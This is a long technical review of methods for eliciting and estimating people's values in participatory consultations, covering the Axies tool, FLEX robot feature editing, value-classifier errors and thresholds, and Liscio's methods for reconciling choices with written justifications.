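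During the first phase, exploration, software chooses which opinion each annotator reads next. It converts every opinion, and every value the annotator has noted, into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. For each unread opinion, it calculates the distance to the nearest item among the opinions anyone in the group has seen and the values this annotator has noted. It then shows the annotator the unread opinion with the greatest distance.

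Suppose three unread comments about energy lie at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 from the nearest covered item. The annotator sees the farthest one, which argues that villages near wind turbines should share the profits, and adds the value "fair distribution". If another of the comments also concerns profits, its distance shrinks and it moves down the queue. Reading every opinion would be impractical for a collection like the COVID-19 one, which has 59,461.

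The annotator gives each value a name and keywords, and can look up similar opinions to clarify a vague one. A chart showing which opinions led to changes helps the annotator decide when to stop.

In the second phase, consolidation, the people who wrote two similar values explain what they meant, with the original opinions available for reference. The group can merge the two values, reword them to make the difference clearer, or leave them as they are. Finally, the group writes a defining goal for each value, a sentence stating what someone who holds it wants. For example, the goal for "economic prosperity" is to be able to afford what you need.

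Liscio reports that exploration took a little over an hour per person and consolidation just under two. A group of three therefore needs about nine person-hours to produce a list, not counting the time to label justifications with it.

Axies starts from an empty list of values, but an analyst revising a model could enter the model's existing values first. The software would then begin with the opinions furthest from anything on the list, where a missing value is most likely to appear. It would also show jokes and off-topic remarks early, so someone would still have to judge whether each remark reveals a missing value.

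### Context-specific values against Schwartz's list

Liscio compared the four Axies lists, two for COVID-19 and two for energy, with Schwartz's ten general values. Two graduate students with policy backgrounds rated how useful it would be for a policy maker to know citizens' preferences about each value. Then 72 crowd workers rated how clear the values were and used them to label opinions.

The table gives the differences as Cliff's delta, which ranges from −1 to 1. If one rating is drawn at random from each list, Cliff's delta is the chance that the rating from the context-specific list is higher minus the chance that it is lower.

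| Measure | COVID-19 lists against Schwartz | Energy lists against Schwartz |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for a policy decision | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Clarity | −0.37 (not significant) | −0.74 |
| Labels per opinion | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.43 | 0.39 |

People found the definitions of Schwartz's values clearer than those of the energy values, but they agreed with each other more often when applying the context-specific values. Someone choosing a list for labelling by clarity ratings alone would therefore have picked the wrong one. However, agreement was low for every list, and a context-specific list improved it only in its own context. The COVID-19 values did no better than Schwartz's for energy decisions.

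The evidence has some weak points. The two energy lists contain 14 and 13 values and Schwartz's has ten, so workers using the energy lists had more labels to choose from. This may explain part of the difference in labels per opinion. Only two people rated usefulness, and they discussed their disagreements before giving final ratings. Liscio also didn't test Axies against the same procedure without the software, so the results support drawing lists from people's own opinions more than they support the way the software orders those opinions.

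### Adding features to a robot from typed corrections

In 2020, Bobu and colleagues suggested that a robot with very low confidence might switch to a richer set of features instead of just learning less. In 2021, Bobu and others followed this with Feature Expansive Reward Learning, one of several methods that learn new features from data instead of relying on a designer to list them. More recent work uses language, since a person's movement shows what they want but not why.

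*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), by researchers at MIT and New York University, presents a system called FLEX. A person types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and a language model edits the robot's features in three steps:

1. **Add.** The model checks whether the current features already cover the correction. If they don't, it proposes a new one and writes code to measure it.
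2. **Generalise.** The model works out the intention behind the correction and broadens features that are too narrow, for example from laptops to all electronic devices.
3. **Mask.** The model removes features that have no bearing on the task.

The robot then re-estimates the weights from demonstrations of the task. The order of the steps matters because a new feature may need broadening, and the decision to remove a feature should be based on its final form.

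The researchers tested FLEX in a simple grid world with seven combinations of faults. They compared it with three other methods, one that can only add features, one that starts from a long list and removes items, and one that uses a single prompt to rewrite the whole list at once. Scores range from 0 for the worst behaviour to 1 for the best possible.

| Method | Missing feature | Feature too narrow | Irrelevant feature | All three faults |
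|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add only | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Start long, then remove | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Single prompt | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The add-only method matched FLEX when a feature was missing, but did much worse when an existing feature was too narrow. An analyst who responds to every objection by adding a new value would have the same problem when an existing value is too narrow.

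Each step still went wrong in some of its 105 trials: adding in 8.6%, generalising in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If these errors are independent, about 17% of complete edits contain at least one. FLEX used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a current model would probably do better.

In a second test, a robot arm received five corrections in a row while the objects on the table changed. At one point a phone lay next to the laptop. The robot's features covered only the laptop, but it avoided both objects, and the user in the example was satisfied. The missing phone feature became apparent only when someone took the laptop away. Good behaviour in familiar situations is therefore poor evidence that a robot's list of features is complete.

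Twelve people then typed their own corrections for a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method on task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unwanted changes. Against the method that starts long, only the difference in understanding was significant.

These participants conveyed preferences chosen by the researchers, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, which a language model can easily guess. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that the approach fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which are the ones that most need to come from the person. A language model might generalise a villager's objection to turbines on a dyke into concern for the landscape, when the villager actually objected to outsiders owning them. Before accepting a broader value, the analyst can show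 the villager a new case it would cover and ask whether the same concern applies.

### General or context-specific, experts or participants

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2026) points out that guidelines for AI often describe values so generally that developers have to interpret them for each case. A context-specific list of values provides some of that interpretation in advance, but it may be too narrow to show wider effects or to compare with other lists. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* recommends values that fit the context within reasonably broad categories.

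Analysts can also combine the two. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* starts from values that a design should promote and general principles it should respect, then adds values found only in the context at hand. For care robots, one of these is emotional attachment. Analysts need to be more cautious with such a starting list when they model what people actually value, because a person may care little about a principle that a design ought to respect.

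A revised model should usually take its value labels and priorities from the context-specific list and link each value to a general one where a link exists. Liscio's results suggest that many of these links will be inexact. Schwartz's self-direction and universalism each overlapped with several energy-specific values, while stimulation and tradition overlapped with hardly any.

The choice between experts and participants depends on the task. Experts have usually drawn up general lists of values without involving the people the lists describe. In Axies, researchers write the list but must base each value on something a participant wrote. This still leaves out people who didn't participate. Liscio notes that the COVID-19 lists, which come from residents' opinions, may not capture the values of healthcare providers.

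Participants can do more of the work of adding a value. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* describes a process in which they decide where a value applies and which of two values is wiser in a given context. Judgements of wisdom can help decide what an AI system should do, but they don't show what a person values now, so they shouldn't determine what goes on the list of values. Participants could reasonably supply the reasons and confirm the wording, while trained annotators compare entries and remove duplicates. The addition has failed if the people who objected don't recognise their concern in the new entry.

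### When to merge values and when to stop

Two groups can reasonably divide the same concerns into different values. In the energy survey, one Axies group listed "fairness" where the other listed both "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits". Liscio measured such overlaps with the Jaccard similarity, the number of opinions that have both labels divided by the number that have at least one. If 20 opinions have the first label, 15 have the second and 10 have both, the similarity is 10 / 25 = 0.4.

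A high figure identifies pairs of values to discuss, but it doesn't justify merging them. Residents may often mention cost and landscape together because the two conflict. A better test is whether an option could serve one value while harming the other, and whether people would then disagree about which matters more. If so, merging the values would hide the disagreement the model is supposed to represent.

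Keeping near-duplicate values separate also has drawbacks. Suppose 12 justifications for large-scale generation mention regional benefits and another 12 mention equal opportunities. Neither value reaches method C's threshold of 20 labels, so both get a 0 for that option. If they were merged into "fairness", the combined value would have 24 labels and get a 1.

Annotators who use Axies judge for themselves when to stop. Bravansky and colleagues use a numerical rule instead. Their software repeatedly adds the feature that most helps a language model predict the wording of the texts, and stops when no remaining feature helps or the list reaches a set size. In tests on encyclopedia entries, news articles and product reviews, the features chosen this way matched known categories better than features produced by asking a model for them. However, a feature can help predict how people write without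 being a reason for their choices, so the rule is better for finding candidate values than for deciding when a value list is complete.

The amount of data also limits how many values a model can rank. The model must determine the order of 10 pairs for five values and 153 pairs for 18, but the justifications in Súdwest-Fryslân carry only a few labels per person. A rare value can still stay on the list, so that annotators can label it and people can see it, while the model marks its priority as unknown until there is enough evidence.

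### What to relabel and re-estimate

The new value first needs a definition that distinguishes it from related values. If the new value is the fair distribution of benefits and burdens, for example, annotators must know whether "the profits should stay in the village" counts as fairness, cost-effectiveness or both.

Annotators going back through the justifications can find the obvious cases quickly by searching for similar wording, then check a random sample of the rest to estimate how many the search missed. If 4 out of 200 sampled justifications concern fairness, about 60 of the remaining 3,000 probably do too. If the annotators use a classifier, they also need to correct its old training examples, or it will keep learning to label remarks about fairness as cost-effectiveness.

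Method C calculates each value's score separately, so adding a row to the value-option matrix leaves the other scores unchanged. The resident who chose large-scale generation for its shared profits would gain a score for fairness, but her exaggerated scores for cost-effectiveness and landscape would remain. Correcting those requires a matrix that reflects her own reasons.

Fitted weights adjust when a value is added to the list, but the existing choices may not determine how. Amber's earlier choices fixed only the combined weight of care and mental health, at 0.8. Once care is on the list, weights of 0.6 for care and 0.2 for mental health fit those choices perfectly, but so do 0.1 and 0.7. Only choices that separate the two values can determine the weight of each. Until Amber has made some, the model should specify only the total of 0.8.

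## Finding and correcting misread justifications

A value list can cover everything a person cares about and still produce a wrong model if her words are mislabelled. In Súdwest-Fryslân, people labelled all 3,229 justifications by hand. Larger consultations leave most of the labelling to software, which makes a few recognisable kinds of mistake.

### From text to label

Early programs counted words from a dictionary compiled for each value. Most current ones use a language model, which either learns from examples that people have labelled or follows written instructions. A trained classifier gives each justification a separate probability for every value, and a decision rule, usually a threshold, turns these into labels. With a threshold of 0.5, a justification that gets 0.7 for cost-effectiveness and 0.4 for landscape receives only the cost-effectiveness label.

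Researchers usually summarise a classifier's mistakes with an F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are right, and recall is the share of the right labels that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Liscio and colleagues trained a Dutch language model on the energy survey and reached an F1 score of 0.64. Translating the survey and using English models gave 0.65. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.64 would mean that about a third of the assigned labels were wrong and about a third of the correct labels were missing. Labels counted as correct if they matched the annotators' reading, since nobody asked the residents what they meant.

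### Neighbouring values

When models choose the wrong value, they often pick one close to the right one. Schwartz arranges his ten values in a circle, with compatible motives next to each other. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, the study of 1,000 Russian texts, 20 language models chose the right value first 68.3% of the time and included it among their three choices 89.2% of the time. Of the wrong first choices, 50.9% were next to the right value on the circle, compared with the 24.4% expected by chance given how often each model used each label.

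Eight confusions between values recurred across models. The table shows four of them, with the share of texts about the first value that the models labelled as the second.

| Value in the text | Label given instead | Frequency | Reverse error | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% | Concern for everyone becomes care for particular people |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% | Following a rule becomes the safety it brings |
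| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% | An inherited custom becomes obedience |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% | Novelty becomes pleasure |

If two values are equally common and models mistake each for the other at similar rates, the errors mostly cancel out in the totals, though they still misrepresent individuals. Errors that run only one way distort the totals too. The models identified only 47.5% of the texts about universalism, but 83.3% of the texts they labeled as universalism were about it. An analyst can therefore trust a universalism label more than its absence.

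The pattern of errors also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. Models from the same family made errors no more similar than those of models from different families, so an analyst needs to measure the errors of the specific model they use.

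Some of these errors are defensible readings, since the two people who labelled each text chose the same value only 62.4% of the time. But their disagreement explains little of the result. On the 611 texts where both people confirmed the reference label, the models' accuracy rose only to 70.6%, and all eight confusions remained. The prompt may explain more, because it listed the values without the definitions the human annotators had. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, was right 85.9% of the time. It is fairly small, so the strongest current models would probably do better.

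### Values the writer rejects

A resident who calls storage too expensive mentions cost-effectiveness, but as a reason against the option. A classifier that records only whether a value is present can't record that distinction. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study of Reddit posts that recorded both whether a value was present and the writer's attitude to it. The study found strong opposition to conformity in forums for vegans and for people who want to abolish the monarchy. Counting mentions alone would have suggested that members of these forums valued conformity.

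Complaining that a value is under threat is different from rejecting it. Someone who writes that villagers have no say over the turbines supports self-determination, so her comment should get the same label as one that praises local control.

Liscio and colleagues propose labels that range from positive to negative. The energy survey can't provide training examples for these labels, because its annotators recorded a value only when it supported the choice. Someone would first have to reread the justifications and record the values that count against an option.

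### Words that change meaning between contexts

The same word can signal different values in different debates. In an energy consultation, for example, "power" usually means electricity. Before today's language models, the main question was whether a classifier trained on one topic would work on another at all.

Liscio tested this with the tweets that annotators had sorted by moral category. The tweets cover seven topics, including the Baltimore protests, Hurricane Sandy and a presidential election, and the results are averages over all seven.

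| Training | F1 on the new topic |
|---|---|
| None (call every tweet "nonmoral") | 0.46 |
| The six other topics | 0.65 |
| The new topic only | 0.73 |
| The six other topics, then the new one | 0.74 |

Training a classifier on other topics first helped most with rare values and when there were few examples from the new topic. A classifier trained this way needed only 10% of the new topic's tweets to match one trained from scratch on 90% of them. But training on the new topic made it worse at the original six, where its F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.66 and its most common mistake became missing a value altogether.

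Liscio then developed Tomea, a method for finding which words a classifier relies on in each context. It removes words from a text in different combinations, measures how much the likelihood of each label changes, and adds up each word's effect over the whole collection of texts. The researchers rescaled these effects so that an average word scores 0.

"Treason" scored 2.6 for the betrayal category in tweets about All Lives Matter and 24.6 in tweets about Black Lives Matter. "Embarrassing" strongly suggested degradation in the Baltimore tweets (27.2) but had no effect in those about Hurricane Sandy (−0.1). "Looting" pointed to harm in one collection of tweets and to cheating in another.

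The more the word effects differed between two topics, the worse a classifier trained on one did on the other (a correlation of −0.79). Crowd workers who compared the word lists agreed only moderately with Tomea's distances, with an average correlation of 0.4. Agreement was high for fairness (0.74) and absent for purity (−0.05). Tomea is therefore more useful for finding suspicious words than for certifying that a classifier is safe to reuse. An analyst who borrows a classifier from another consultation can read the words that influence each label and look for any that have a different meaning in the new consultation.

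*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) describes a later classifier that transferred well to four other collections without further training. On short descriptions of immoral behaviour, its AUC for authority was 0.95, meaning that a random text about authority had a 95% chance of scoring higher than a random text that wasn't about it. But AUC depends only on how the classifier orders the texts. It doesn't show where to set the threshold for assigning a label, so a classifier with a high AUC can still assign far too many or far too few labels in a new context.

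### How the threshold changes the counts

In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) applied different thresholds to the same classifier. They compared its labels for 19 values with experts' labels on 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. The F1 scores in the table are averages over the values, so rare values count as much as common ones.

| Decision rule | Labels compared with the experts' | F1 |
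|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 for every value | 39% too few | 0.284 |
| The single threshold with the best F1 | 28% too many | 0.335 |
| A threshold for each value, set so that the classifier uses the label as often as annotators did | 1% too many | 0.336 |

The last two rules have almost the same F1 but very different totals. F1 ignores sentences that the classifier correctly leaves unlabelled, so for a rare value, assigning the label generously raises the score. An analyst who tunes a classifier for F1, as researchers usually do, will tend to overcount.

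Wrong totals can change individual rankings in the energy survey because of method C's threshold of 20 labels. Suppose a classifier misses 39% of the labels, spread evenly over the table. Four of the 21 ones in the value-option matrix then become zeros. The participant in the method C example would see these changes:

| Value | Score with the annotators' labels | Score with 39% of labels missing |
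|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 100 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 60 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 50 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

Landscape drops from third place to fourth, and leadership moves up to tie with cooperation for second. The participant's points and everything she wrote are unchanged.

Matching each threshold to the annotators' totals works only if the new texts resemble the annotated ones. When Yeste and Rosso counted labels separately for each of the nine languages the documents were written in, the totals were off by an average of 16.5%.

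### Comparing groups

Unequal error rates can create a difference between groups that isn't there, as in the earlier example of farmers and townspeople. Equal error rates also cause trouble, because they shrink real differences. In an example from Yeste and Rosso, a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences. The classifier finds half of the sentences that express it and wrongly labels 5% of the rest:

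- Manifestos: 0.5 × 14% + 0.05 × 86% = 11.3%
- News: 0.5 × 6% + 0.05 × 94% = 7.7%

The average of the two is nearly right, at 9.5% instead of 10%, but the difference has fallen from 8 points to 3.6. In general,

measured difference = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × real difference

which here is (0.5 − 0.05) × 8 = 3.6. The obvious repair is to divide the measured difference by 0.45. When Yeste and Rosso tried standard corrections of this kind, the differences between manifestos and news came out 2.6 to 3.9 times too large.

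These corrections failed because they assume that the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both groups. The classifier wrongly found concern for other people's welfare in 8.1% of the manifesto sentences that lacked it, but in only 2.8% of such news sentences. It also found a larger share of the real cases in manifestos. These errors had already enlarged the measured difference between manifestos and news, and the correction enlarged it again.

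Checking a sample from each group works better. If people find a value in 14% of the sampled manifesto sentences and the classifier finds it in 11%, the analyst adds three percentage points to the classifier's estimate for all manifestos. The analyst then uses a sample of news to correct the news estimate in the same way. In comparisons between the nine languages, the best version of this method detected 86% of the differences that were statistically significant in the experts' labels, while plain counts detected 49%.

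That result used about 58 annotated documents per language. With about 22, the method still beat plain counts on the clearest differences, but with six it did worse. Even 22 documents contained more than 600 sentences, so a policy team working with one-sentence justifications would need several hundred of them from each group.

The same people should label the samples from all groups. In this collection, a separate team annotated each language, and 86% of the Hebrew sentences received a value label, compared with 30% of the English and French ones. Some of the apparent differences between languages may therefore be differences between teams, and a correction based on their labels would reproduce them.

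Language models that follow instructions need the same checks. Yeste and Rosso gave Gemma-2-9B some labelled examples and asked it to label the sentences. In the model's labels, the value "stimulation" was 3.2 points more common in news than in manifestos, while in the experts' labels it was 4.8 points more common in manifestos. Gemma-2-9B is a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about how often current models would reverse a difference. It does show that such an error can go unnoticed unless someone compares the model's counts with those from human labels.

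### How much label errors change priorities

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) is the most direct test. It estimates the priorities of 12 language models, not people, from their advice in 50 clinical dilemmas. Its labels also describe the options rather than written justifications, so a labeling error is more like an error in the value-option matrix.

Each dilemma has two options. Labels record whether each option promotes, violates or is neutral towards four values: autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. The researchers coded these labels as +1, −1 and 0 and fitted weights to the differences between the options, much as in the kidney study.

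Eight physicians then labelled the options again without seeing the original labels. The researchers replaced a label only if most of the physicians who rated it chose a different one, which happened for 38 of the 400 labels. They then refitted the weights to the models' original choices. The top value stayed the same for six of the 12 models, and the full order of the four values stayed the same for only two.

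Relabelling has this effect because the weights must fit the same choices with different numbers. Suppose one option promotes autonomy, the other violates it, and nothing else differs. The difference in autonomy is 2, so a weight of 0.5 gives the first option log-odds of 2 × 0.5 = 1. If a physician relabels the second option as neutral, the difference becomes 1 and the weight must double to 1 to give the same log-odds.

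Rankings change most easily when the weights are close. Mistral Large's weights, scaled to add up to 1, were 0.33, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.21. In a separate test, the researchers randomly changed 5% of the non-neutral labels to neutral, and the weights moved by an average of 2.3 percentage points, more than the gaps between consecutive weights in Mistral Large's last three. Changing 30% of the labels moved the weights by 7.5 points. A published ranking should therefore include the weights, so that readers can see which positions could switch if a few labels were different.

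The physicians' relabelling changed comparisons between models less than it changed each model's ranking of priorities. When the models were ordered by how closely their priorities resembled those of a panel of physicians, the order was similar before and after relabelling (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means no change). If the same is true of people, an analyst might be able to tell whose priorities are most unusual without knowing anyone's exact ranking.

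### Correcting a label

To reclassify a justification, the analyst first shows Amber, who wrote it, her sentence, the label it received and the definition of that value. She needs the definition because an ordinary word may have a special meaning on the list of values. In the energy survey, for example, "leadership" covers clarity and control over the energy system. Amber can then say whether she meant that value and whether she was for or against it.

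Showing the classifier's three most likely values first would save time, because in the Russian study the right value was among the top three far more often than it was ranked first. The whole list must still be available, or Amber may accept a neighbouring value because it is the best one shown.

Her answer replaces the label on that justification, and later runs of the classifier shouldn't overwrite it, because she knows what she meant better than any annotator does. Correcting the label doesn't establish whether the reason she gave is the one that led to her choice.

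The analyst should also record the kind of mistake, since that determines what to change for everyone else:

- If the classifier chose a neighbouring value, it needs clearer definitions and pairs of examples that show the difference.
- If it keeps missing a value to which it gives moderate probabilities, the threshold for that value is probably too high.
- If it counts rejected values as support, it needs separate labels for and against.
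- If it misreads local wording, it needs training examples from the consultation itself.

One corrected sentence has little effect on a classifier trained on thousands of examples, so the analyst can search for similar justifications, check their labels, and retrain on all of them. If the classifier also serves other consultations, the analyst should keep some of their examples in the training data because of the forgetting that Liscio measured. For a language model that follows instructions, the analyst edits the prompt instead. In either case, the analyst should test the new version on justifications that people have already checked, to see whether fixing one mistake has introduced others.

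The last step is to recompute the priorities, which affects more people than Amber. Retraining may change the labels on other participants' justifications, and the new counts may move a cell of the value-option matrix across the threshold of 20. In Súdwest-Fryslân, that could change the rankings of the 500 people who wrote nothing.

### When readers disagree

Careful readers sometimes see different values in the same sentence. Epstein and colleagues had 1,079 people label 5,211 social media posts with Schwartz's values. Everyone who labeled a post saying that not all disabilities are visible agreed that it expressed concern for others, and nobody saw tradition in it, but they disagreed about humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be humble about judging strangers, and others saw little humility in it.

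People agreed little with each other across the whole collection, and a language model without special training agreed with them even less. Epstein and colleagues then adapted a model to each reader, using a few of that reader's own labels. The adapted model's predictions correlated with the reader's labels 66% more strongly than other people's labels did, and 28% more strongly than the majority's labels did.

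*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) measures something different from the study of untrained models, though their findings seem to conflict. On 4,503 posts from the same collection, its language model came closer to the annotators' consensus than the average annotator did, with a typical error of 1.45 compared with 1.74. If half the readers rate a post's humility at 0 and the other half at 6, a model that predicts 3 matches the average but is wrong about every reader.

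A justification is evidence about the person who wrote it, so her own reading of it matters most for an inferred value model. Epstein and colleagues studied how posts come across to readers, which a company needs to know when it decides which posts to show them. When the writer of a justification is available, asking her what she meant is better than taking a vote among annotators or adapting a model to one of them.

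The person who gave a justification often isn't available to clarify it. Liscio recommends training classifiers on all the annotators' labels instead of only the majority label. In the tweet experiments, more than half of the classifier's "errors" matched at least one annotator's reading, so a majority label can make a reasonable reading look like a mistake.

When annotators disagree about which value a justification expresses, an analyst estimating priorities can split the label between the values. If two annotators think it expresses cooperation and a third thinks it expresses self-determination, it can count as two thirds of a label for cooperation and one third for self-determination. The analyst can also compute the ranking of values once under each reading. If the order of cooperation and self-determination differs between the two rankings, the model should leave it undecided.

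Persistent disagreement about one pair of values may mean that their definitions overlap. In that case, the value list needs revising before anyone corrects more labels.

### Whom to question first

There is rarely time in a consultation to question everyone, so Liscio and colleagues proposed starting with the people whose choices imply a ranking of values furthest from the one their justifications imply, as measured by Kemeny distance. They reasoned that the largest conflicts may reveal the largest labelling mistakes, and that correcting these would quickly improve the classifier for all participants.

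They simulated this strategy on the energy survey:

1. Train a classifier on the justifications of 10% of the participants.
2. Use it to label everyone else's justifications, and compute each person's two rankings.
3. Select the 39 people whose rankings differ most, and look up the correct labels for their justifications.
4. Retrain the classifier with these labels added, and repeat from step 2.

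For comparison, they ran the same procedure with 39 people chosen at random, and with the 145 justifications the classifier was least certain about. The strategy did no better than random selection. All three approaches improved the classifier at about the same rate, and each came close to the accuracy of a classifier trained on all the data once roughly 30% of the justifications were labelled. The estimated rankings also improved at similar rates.

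Liscio and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the accuracy of the rankings depends most on the accuracy of the labels, and in such a small dataset any selection of justifications improved the labels about equally. The other is that the distance may be a poor guide to whom to ask. Large distances were common in this survey, so the team could learn little about a person from a large one. The second explanation fits the strategy's tendency to select people who had given few justifications, since the ties in their justification rankings inflate the distance. This tendency also means the team has to contact more people to collect the same number of labelled justifications.

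The experiment does not show how well the strategy would work in a live consultation, because nobody questioned the participants. The "answers" were labels that annotators had assigned in 2020, so they could not reveal cases where the annotators themselves had misunderstood a justification. Liscio and colleagues also warn that selecting extreme cases may train the classifier on careless or unusual answers. They suggest testing other criteria, such as choosing people whose points differ most from the average or whose rankings contain the most ties.

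Random selection within each group is the sensible default for improving a classifier until someone finds a better criterion. It performed as well as selecting extreme cases in this test, and unlike a sample of extreme cases, a random sample can also show how often the classifier is wrong about each group. A large conflict is still a good reason to contact someone about her own model if she has written enough for the conflict to be meaningful.

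## Re-estimating priorities when choices and justifications conflict

Even when every label is correct, a person's choices and justifications can imply different priorities. Liscio and colleagues propose four methods that use justifications to estimate a ranking of values. All four assume that people can say what mattered to them, which psychologists have disputed for decades.

### Four ways to use justifications

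The invented participant from the method C example gave the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. She justified option 3 (the market decides) by citing leadership and option 4 (large-scale generation) by citing nature and landscape, and wrote nothing about the other options. From her points alone, method C ranks cost-effectiveness first, then cooperation, landscape, leadership and self-determination.

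Method M (for "motivations", the researchers' word for justifications) ignores her points and ranks the five values only by number of citations, so landscape and leadership tie for first place. This method needs no matrix, but it counts a comment on an option that received 5 points as much as a comment on one that received 60. For the 500 residents who wrote nothing, it ranks all five values equally.

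Method TB keeps the ranking from the choices and uses justifications only to break ties. If two values are tied and the person cites one of them in any justification but never cites the other, the cited value ranks higher. This participant's scores contain no ties, so the ranking stays the same. In an example from Liscio and colleagues, someone gives the first four options 30, 40, 10 and 20 points, which leaves leadership and cooperation tied at 80. If that person mentions cooperation but not leadership, cooperation ranks higher.

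Method MC lets justifications override the matrix. Suppose a person cites one value for an option, but her ranking puts another value, which she didn't cite, above it. MC assumes that the higher value had nothing to do with that option for her, and changes its entry from 1 to 0. For this participant:

- Option 3: she cited leadership, and cost-effectiveness, cooperation and landscape all rank above it. MC deletes cost-effectiveness and cooperation. Landscape already had a 0.
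- Option 4: she cited landscape, and cost-effectiveness and cooperation rank above it. MC deletes cost-effectiveness. Cooperation already had a 0.

Cost-effectiveness therefore loses the points from both options and drops from 100 to 50. Cooperation loses the 30 points from option 3 and also ends at 50.

Method MO looks for conflicts between a person's justifications for different options. Suppose a resident cites leadership for option 1 and self-determination for option 2, and the matrix links both values to both options. Her comment on option 1 suggests that leadership matters more to her than self-determination, and her comment on option 2 suggests the opposite. MO assumes that each value mattered to her only for the option where she cited it, so it deletes the entries linking self-determination to option 1 and leadership to option 2. MO changes nothing for the invented participant, because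 the matrix doesn't link landscape to option 3 or leadership to option 4.

Liscio and colleagues also combine the methods by running MO, then MC, then TB. Running MC before MO gave consistently worse results.

| Method | Cost-effectiveness | Landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| M (citations) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TB | 100 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 30 |
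| MO | 100 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| MC | 50 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Combined | 50 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 30 |

The combined method ranks landscape first and leadership second. Cost-effectiveness falls from first place to a tie for third with cooperation, and TB can't break the tie because she cited neither.

### What the new ranking depends on

The Kemeny distance from this participant's justification ranking was 12 for her choice ranking and 3 for the MC ranking. The drop isn't evidence that the MC ranking is right, since MC works by deleting whatever conflicts with the justifications.

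The order of her top two values is also less certain than it looks. Landscape leads leadership 70 to 60 only because other residents' comments link landscape to option 6, which she gave 20 points without writing anything. If an analyst instead weighted each of her citations by the points the option received, leadership would lead 30 to 20.

MC is also sensitive to labels. If her comment on option 4 was really about cost, the combined method would move cost-effectiveness from a tie for third to first, ahead of landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination, in that order. Because a single label can change the ranking this much, an analyst should confirm the labels before using this method.

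MC also cannot add links, only delete them. For example, a resident might put all 100 points on storage and explain that it would bring villages together, which an annotator labels as cooperation. The matrix links storage to cost-effectiveness, landscape and self-determination, so method C scores each of those values at 100 and cooperation at 0. MC deletes the three links, which leaves every value at 0, so cooperation ranks first only because of the tie-break. Entering a 1 for cooperation under storage would record what she wrote more directly.

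In the survey, the combined method reduced the average number of ones in a person's matrix from 21 to about 16. Liscio and colleagues warn that removing ones could cause problems if the matrix starts with fewer of them, or if later consultations keep deleting entries and override earlier results.

MO also has the stranger side effect of taking points from values the person has cited but not from those she never mentioned, because it deletes entries only for cited values. If the invented participant had cited leadership for option 1 and self-determination for option 2, MO would have cut leadership from 60 to 40 and self-determination from 30 to 20, but left cost-effectiveness at 100.

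The published pseudocode for MC doesn't match the description in the text. According to the text, MC deletes a higher-ranked value only if the person didn't cite it. The pseudocode omits this check, so a literal implementation would delete cost-effectiveness from an option even if the person had justified that option by citing both cost-effectiveness and leadership.

### How the methods compared with human judges

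To evaluate the methods, Liscio and colleagues recruited two judges who knew the survey but hadn't taken part in it. The judges read a participant's points and justifications, then compared up to four pairs of values, chosen at random from the pairs on which the methods disagreed. For each pair, they could say that one value mattered more to the participant, that both mattered equally, or that they didn't know.

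The judges made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in 281. Both judges gave an answer on 269 of the same comparisons but agreed on only 122 (45%). Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.247.

On those 122 comparisons, the combined method matched the judges 2.64 times as often as method C did. Method M did nearly as well as the combined method, and MC also beat method C. MO did slightly worse than method C, possibly because it subtracts points from the values people cite.

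The ratio makes the combined method look better than the evidence warrants. There were only 122 comparisons to match, so method C matched at most 46 of them, or 38%. Guessing at random among three answers would match about a third. Method C is also an unusually weak way to use choices, because its matrix ranks cost-effectiveness first or tied for first for everyone. The result therefore doesn't show that justifications would outperform a model with weights fitted to many choices by the same person.

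*Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reported a ratio of 3.31 from the same number of comparisons. Its matrix links cooperation to option 4, although that link falls three labels short of the threshold. The later version has a 0 in that cell. If this correction explains the later version's lower ratio, changing one cell reduced the main result by a fifth.

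Because the judges had also read the justifications, the evaluation may favour the methods that use them. A comment about the horizon suggests to a reader that the participant values landscape, while a list of points mentions no value. The evaluation therefore shows which methods match an outsider's reading of the same text, not which ones recover the participant's own priorities. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that asking the participants would be the most effective test.

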